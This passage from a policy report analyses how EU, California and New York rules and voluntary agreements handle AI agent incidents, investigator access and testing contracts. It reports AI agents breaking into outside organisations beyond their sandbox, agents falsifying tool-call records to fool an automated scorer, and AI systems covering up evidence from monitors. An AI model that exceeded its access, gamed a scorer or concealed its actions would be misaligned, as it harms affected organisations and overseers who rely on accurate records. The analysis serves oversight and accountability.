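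According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to such tests.

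Their argument rests on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model or system on the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and assess whether it meets the rules. An agent that breaks into a real company is acting in the real world, but a developer can reasonably reply that it planned a simulation and that an accident doesn't turn a simulation into a real-world test as the Act defines it.

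The exemption seems strongest for an internal model that OpenAI had not intended for production, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It is weaker for a model already on the market, because it covers only the period before release. The Code describes incident reporting as covering a model's entire lifecycle, which supports a broad reading of the Act's reporting duty, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act.

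If the exemption does apply, a developer would have to report a serious incident caused by a released model with all its safeguards on, but not the same incident caused by an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

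- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

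The Mythos 5 package incident probably fits none of these. Nobody was hurt, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. The OpenAI incident comes closer to the last kind, because agents falsified records of their tool calls. However, they did so to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether automated scoring counts as monitoring and whether small tests of the technique increased catastrophic risk.

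An incident report under California's SB 53 needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer could write one without consulting a network log. The law does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use. It also lets members of the public report incidents, so an affected party doesn't have to wait for the developer.

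New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and the main difference for incident reports is the deadline. Developers must report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Covers internal tests? | Requires network records? |
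|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | Usually 15 days, sooner for the gravest | Generally not before release | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 and the Code | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days for the first report | Disputed | No |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Yes, if the incident qualifies | No |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Probably, if the incident qualifies | No |

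If all the reporting rules had applied to the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's deadlines had started on 20 July, when the two companies matched their evidence, OpenAI would have had to report to New York by 23 July, the AI Office by 25 July and California by 4 August. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July, so it could have met all three deadlines. A developer that takes months to find an incident can also meet them, because they start only once the developer knows about the incident. The laws therefore give developers little direct reason to search old logs.

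None of these duties requires the developer to tell the affected party.

### The White House accord and NIST's guidance

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that companies should have: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the others. The internal controls should ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.

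The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has now agreed to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

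None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, specifies which records to keep. The accord could still improve logging, because an auditor can't check whether a company detects intrusions without seeing its alerts and some of the underlying records. The January standards are the obvious place to require these records, but each company sets its own standards and the accord creates no new regulatory requirement. A company could therefore satisfy the accord with a policy that doesn't mention network logs.

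NIST's work on audit controls, agent identity and incident readiness, described earlier, is more specific but equally voluntary for private developers. A buyer or testing partner can make any of it binding by writing it into a contract, which may be the fastest way to do so.

### What regulators and affected parties can demand

Regulators can ask for records beyond the short incident reports. Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a general-purpose model provider for any additional information it needs to assess compliance, and national authorities can ask for the logs of a high-risk system. Both must protect trade secrets, and they can obtain a log only if the developer made one.

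Legislators have less leverage. Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic in November for the unredacted version of a METR report on AI research at the company. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the material was commercially sensitive, and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied that day, in a letter of the same title, that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report but didn't prevent the company from sharing it confidentially. He asked for a copy by 11 December. A committee investigating an agent incident could meet the same refusal, although this report wasn't about one.

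To get an agent's logs, an affected party usually has to rely on the developer's goodwill or go to court. A lawsuit can force disclosure, but that may take months, and the affected company may have legal duties to meet sooner. Under the GDPR, for example, it generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify its regulator, and should give the approximate number of people and records involved where possible. If the company's own logs are poor, the agent's logs may be the only way to find those numbers.

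### Investigators' terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

Independent investigators can see more than an affected party and publish more than a regulator usually would, but the developer decides whether to give them access. On 28 July, METR published a framework for such investigations. Researchers would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or work in the original environments, and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

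The next day, METR and Redwood agreed terms with OpenAI for a much smaller investigation. Wijk and colleagues had to answer seven questions about the models, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and the benchmark's influence. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on its premises and later invited them back twice. They could request data but could not access OpenAI's infrastructure directly.

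The agreement excluded the extent of the security compromise, the effectiveness of safeguards, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. These exclusions matter to affected parties because an investigator could answer all seven questions, which were about how the agents behaved, without establishing which organisations the agents had entered or what they had left there.

Anthropic announced broader access for METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the aim is to close the gap between what a company understands about its own systems and what evaluators understand. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), sets out the main terms.

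| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, from July | METR at Anthropic, from October |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Three people | Six people |
| Data | Transcripts and message-board data that OpenAI supplied | Internal tools, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Staff | Detailed talks with nine researchers | Employees encouraged to share information as they would with colleagues |
| Subject | Seven agreed questions about one incident | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
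| Permitted redactions | Any non-public information, except the scope and terms | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
| Comment on redactions | A summary statement on whether they removed anything important | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified |

Anthropic also gave up any veto over publication, which it had kept as recently as its August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let the company block the review or redact any part of it. They saw only the risk report itself, and Anthropic made no redactions.

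The new terms look clearly better for an incident investigation, but the first results are mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report that Byrne requested, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For that assessment, the company could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories in its October announcement. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers what kinds of evidence were removed.

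OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR sample model checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and misalignment monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but a sample could easily miss a single case in which an agent entered someone's database. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

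Apollo's terms could be a problem in an incident because they bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a log store was switched off for a weekend, Apollo would need a record of the gap or OpenAI's attestation before it could report this. However, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest.

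METR's own proposals in October went beyond access to transcripts. One was to assess developers' monitoring, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to this. METR also argued in its *Updates* that developers should treat the tools that observe agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. This is sensible, since complete access to a transcript is much less useful if an agent could have changed it. Later that month, METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system during three weeks of testing.

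All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the OpenAI investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, praised the investigators but argued that their access to future incidents depends entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. Anthropic compares its scheme to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, but METR works under an agreement rather than with the legal powers those examiners have.

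Cotra (2026), who was one of the three investigators at OpenAI, argues more basically in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on evaluators' opaque judgements. Publishing more of the evidence would let other researchers check those judgements. This seems achievable for agent incidents, as Anthropic has already released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 package run.

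### Contracts with testing partners

Anthropic's incidents happened in environments that Irregular had supplied, so some of the evidence lay outside Anthropic's systems. Usually, only the outside company that operates a sandbox can record the traffic leaving it. The developer may also hold records that its partner lacks. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, when the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, it received only summaries of the model's reasoning through the API and cautioned that these might be less faithful than the original reasoning.

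After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the sandbox should be able to connect only to the model's API, with the API keys stored outside the sandbox. Before the tests, the organisation should have the model try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.

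The published practices ask partners to monitor network activity during each run, but don't require them to keep the resulting records or hand them over. A partner could therefore watch the traffic live, delete the data that evening and still follow every item on the list. Private contracts may fill this gap. A workable agreement would cover at least the following:

| Record | Who usually holds it | What the contract should require |
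|---|---|---|
| Egress records and address assignments | Partner that runs the sandbox | Keep them as long as the transcripts, and hand over copies within 24 hours of an alert |
| Action log | Whoever runs the harness | Send each entry to a store that the other company can also read |
| Full reasoning text | Developer | Preserve it, and give the partner access during an investigation |
| Sandbox configuration and test prompts | Partner, often with a copy at the developer | Keep every version, with the date and the person who approved it |
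| Messages with affected parties | Whichever company contacted them | Share them the same day, so that affected parties don't get conflicting accounts |

The duties should continue after the contract ends and apply to any subcontractor, such as a cloud provider. The contract should also name the company that contacts affected parties. Otherwise each company may assume the other will do it, much as Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access.

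Partners may object that their network logs contain other customers' traffic or reveal how their tests work. Giving each developer's tests a separate network segment largely solves the first problem. For the second, the contract can limit the use of the logs to investigating incidents.

### Liability and trade secrets against affected parties' evidence

A developer that hands over a detailed log may give the recipient evidence for a lawsuit. Lowenstein Sandler lists several possible grounds for claims after the 2026 incidents, including breach of a platform's terms, computer-intrusion laws and misrepresentation to real people. The firm also notes that several parties hold records of such an incident and have different interests in how those records are interpreted. The agent's reasoning text could become some of the most contested evidence, because what the agent understood about its surroundings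 may affect judgements about foreseeability and supervision.

Withholding the log protects a company less than it may expect. Once a company in the US can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant records, and a court can penalise it for losing them. Having lawyers commission the investigation may not keep the findings private either. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had arranged the work. A detailed log can also limit a claim, for example by showing that an agent read 40 customer records and not the whole database.

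Trade secrets are a better reason for caution, because transcripts can reveal how a company trains and tests its models. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they were worried about trade secrets. An attack transcript can also help other attackers.

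But an affected party needs very little of that material. It needs to know when the agent acted on its systems, which addresses, accounts and credentials the agent used, which commands it ran, what data it got back and what it left behind. Almost all of this concerns the affected party's own systems, so the developer has a weak claim to keep it secret. The developer can leave out the reasoning text, the other targets and the details of its test.

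The affected party then has to trust that the extract is complete. An independent investigator with access to the full log could check the extract against it to see whether the developer left out anything about the affected party. The investigator would need permission to tell the affected party the result directly, and none of the terms published so far clearly gives that permission.
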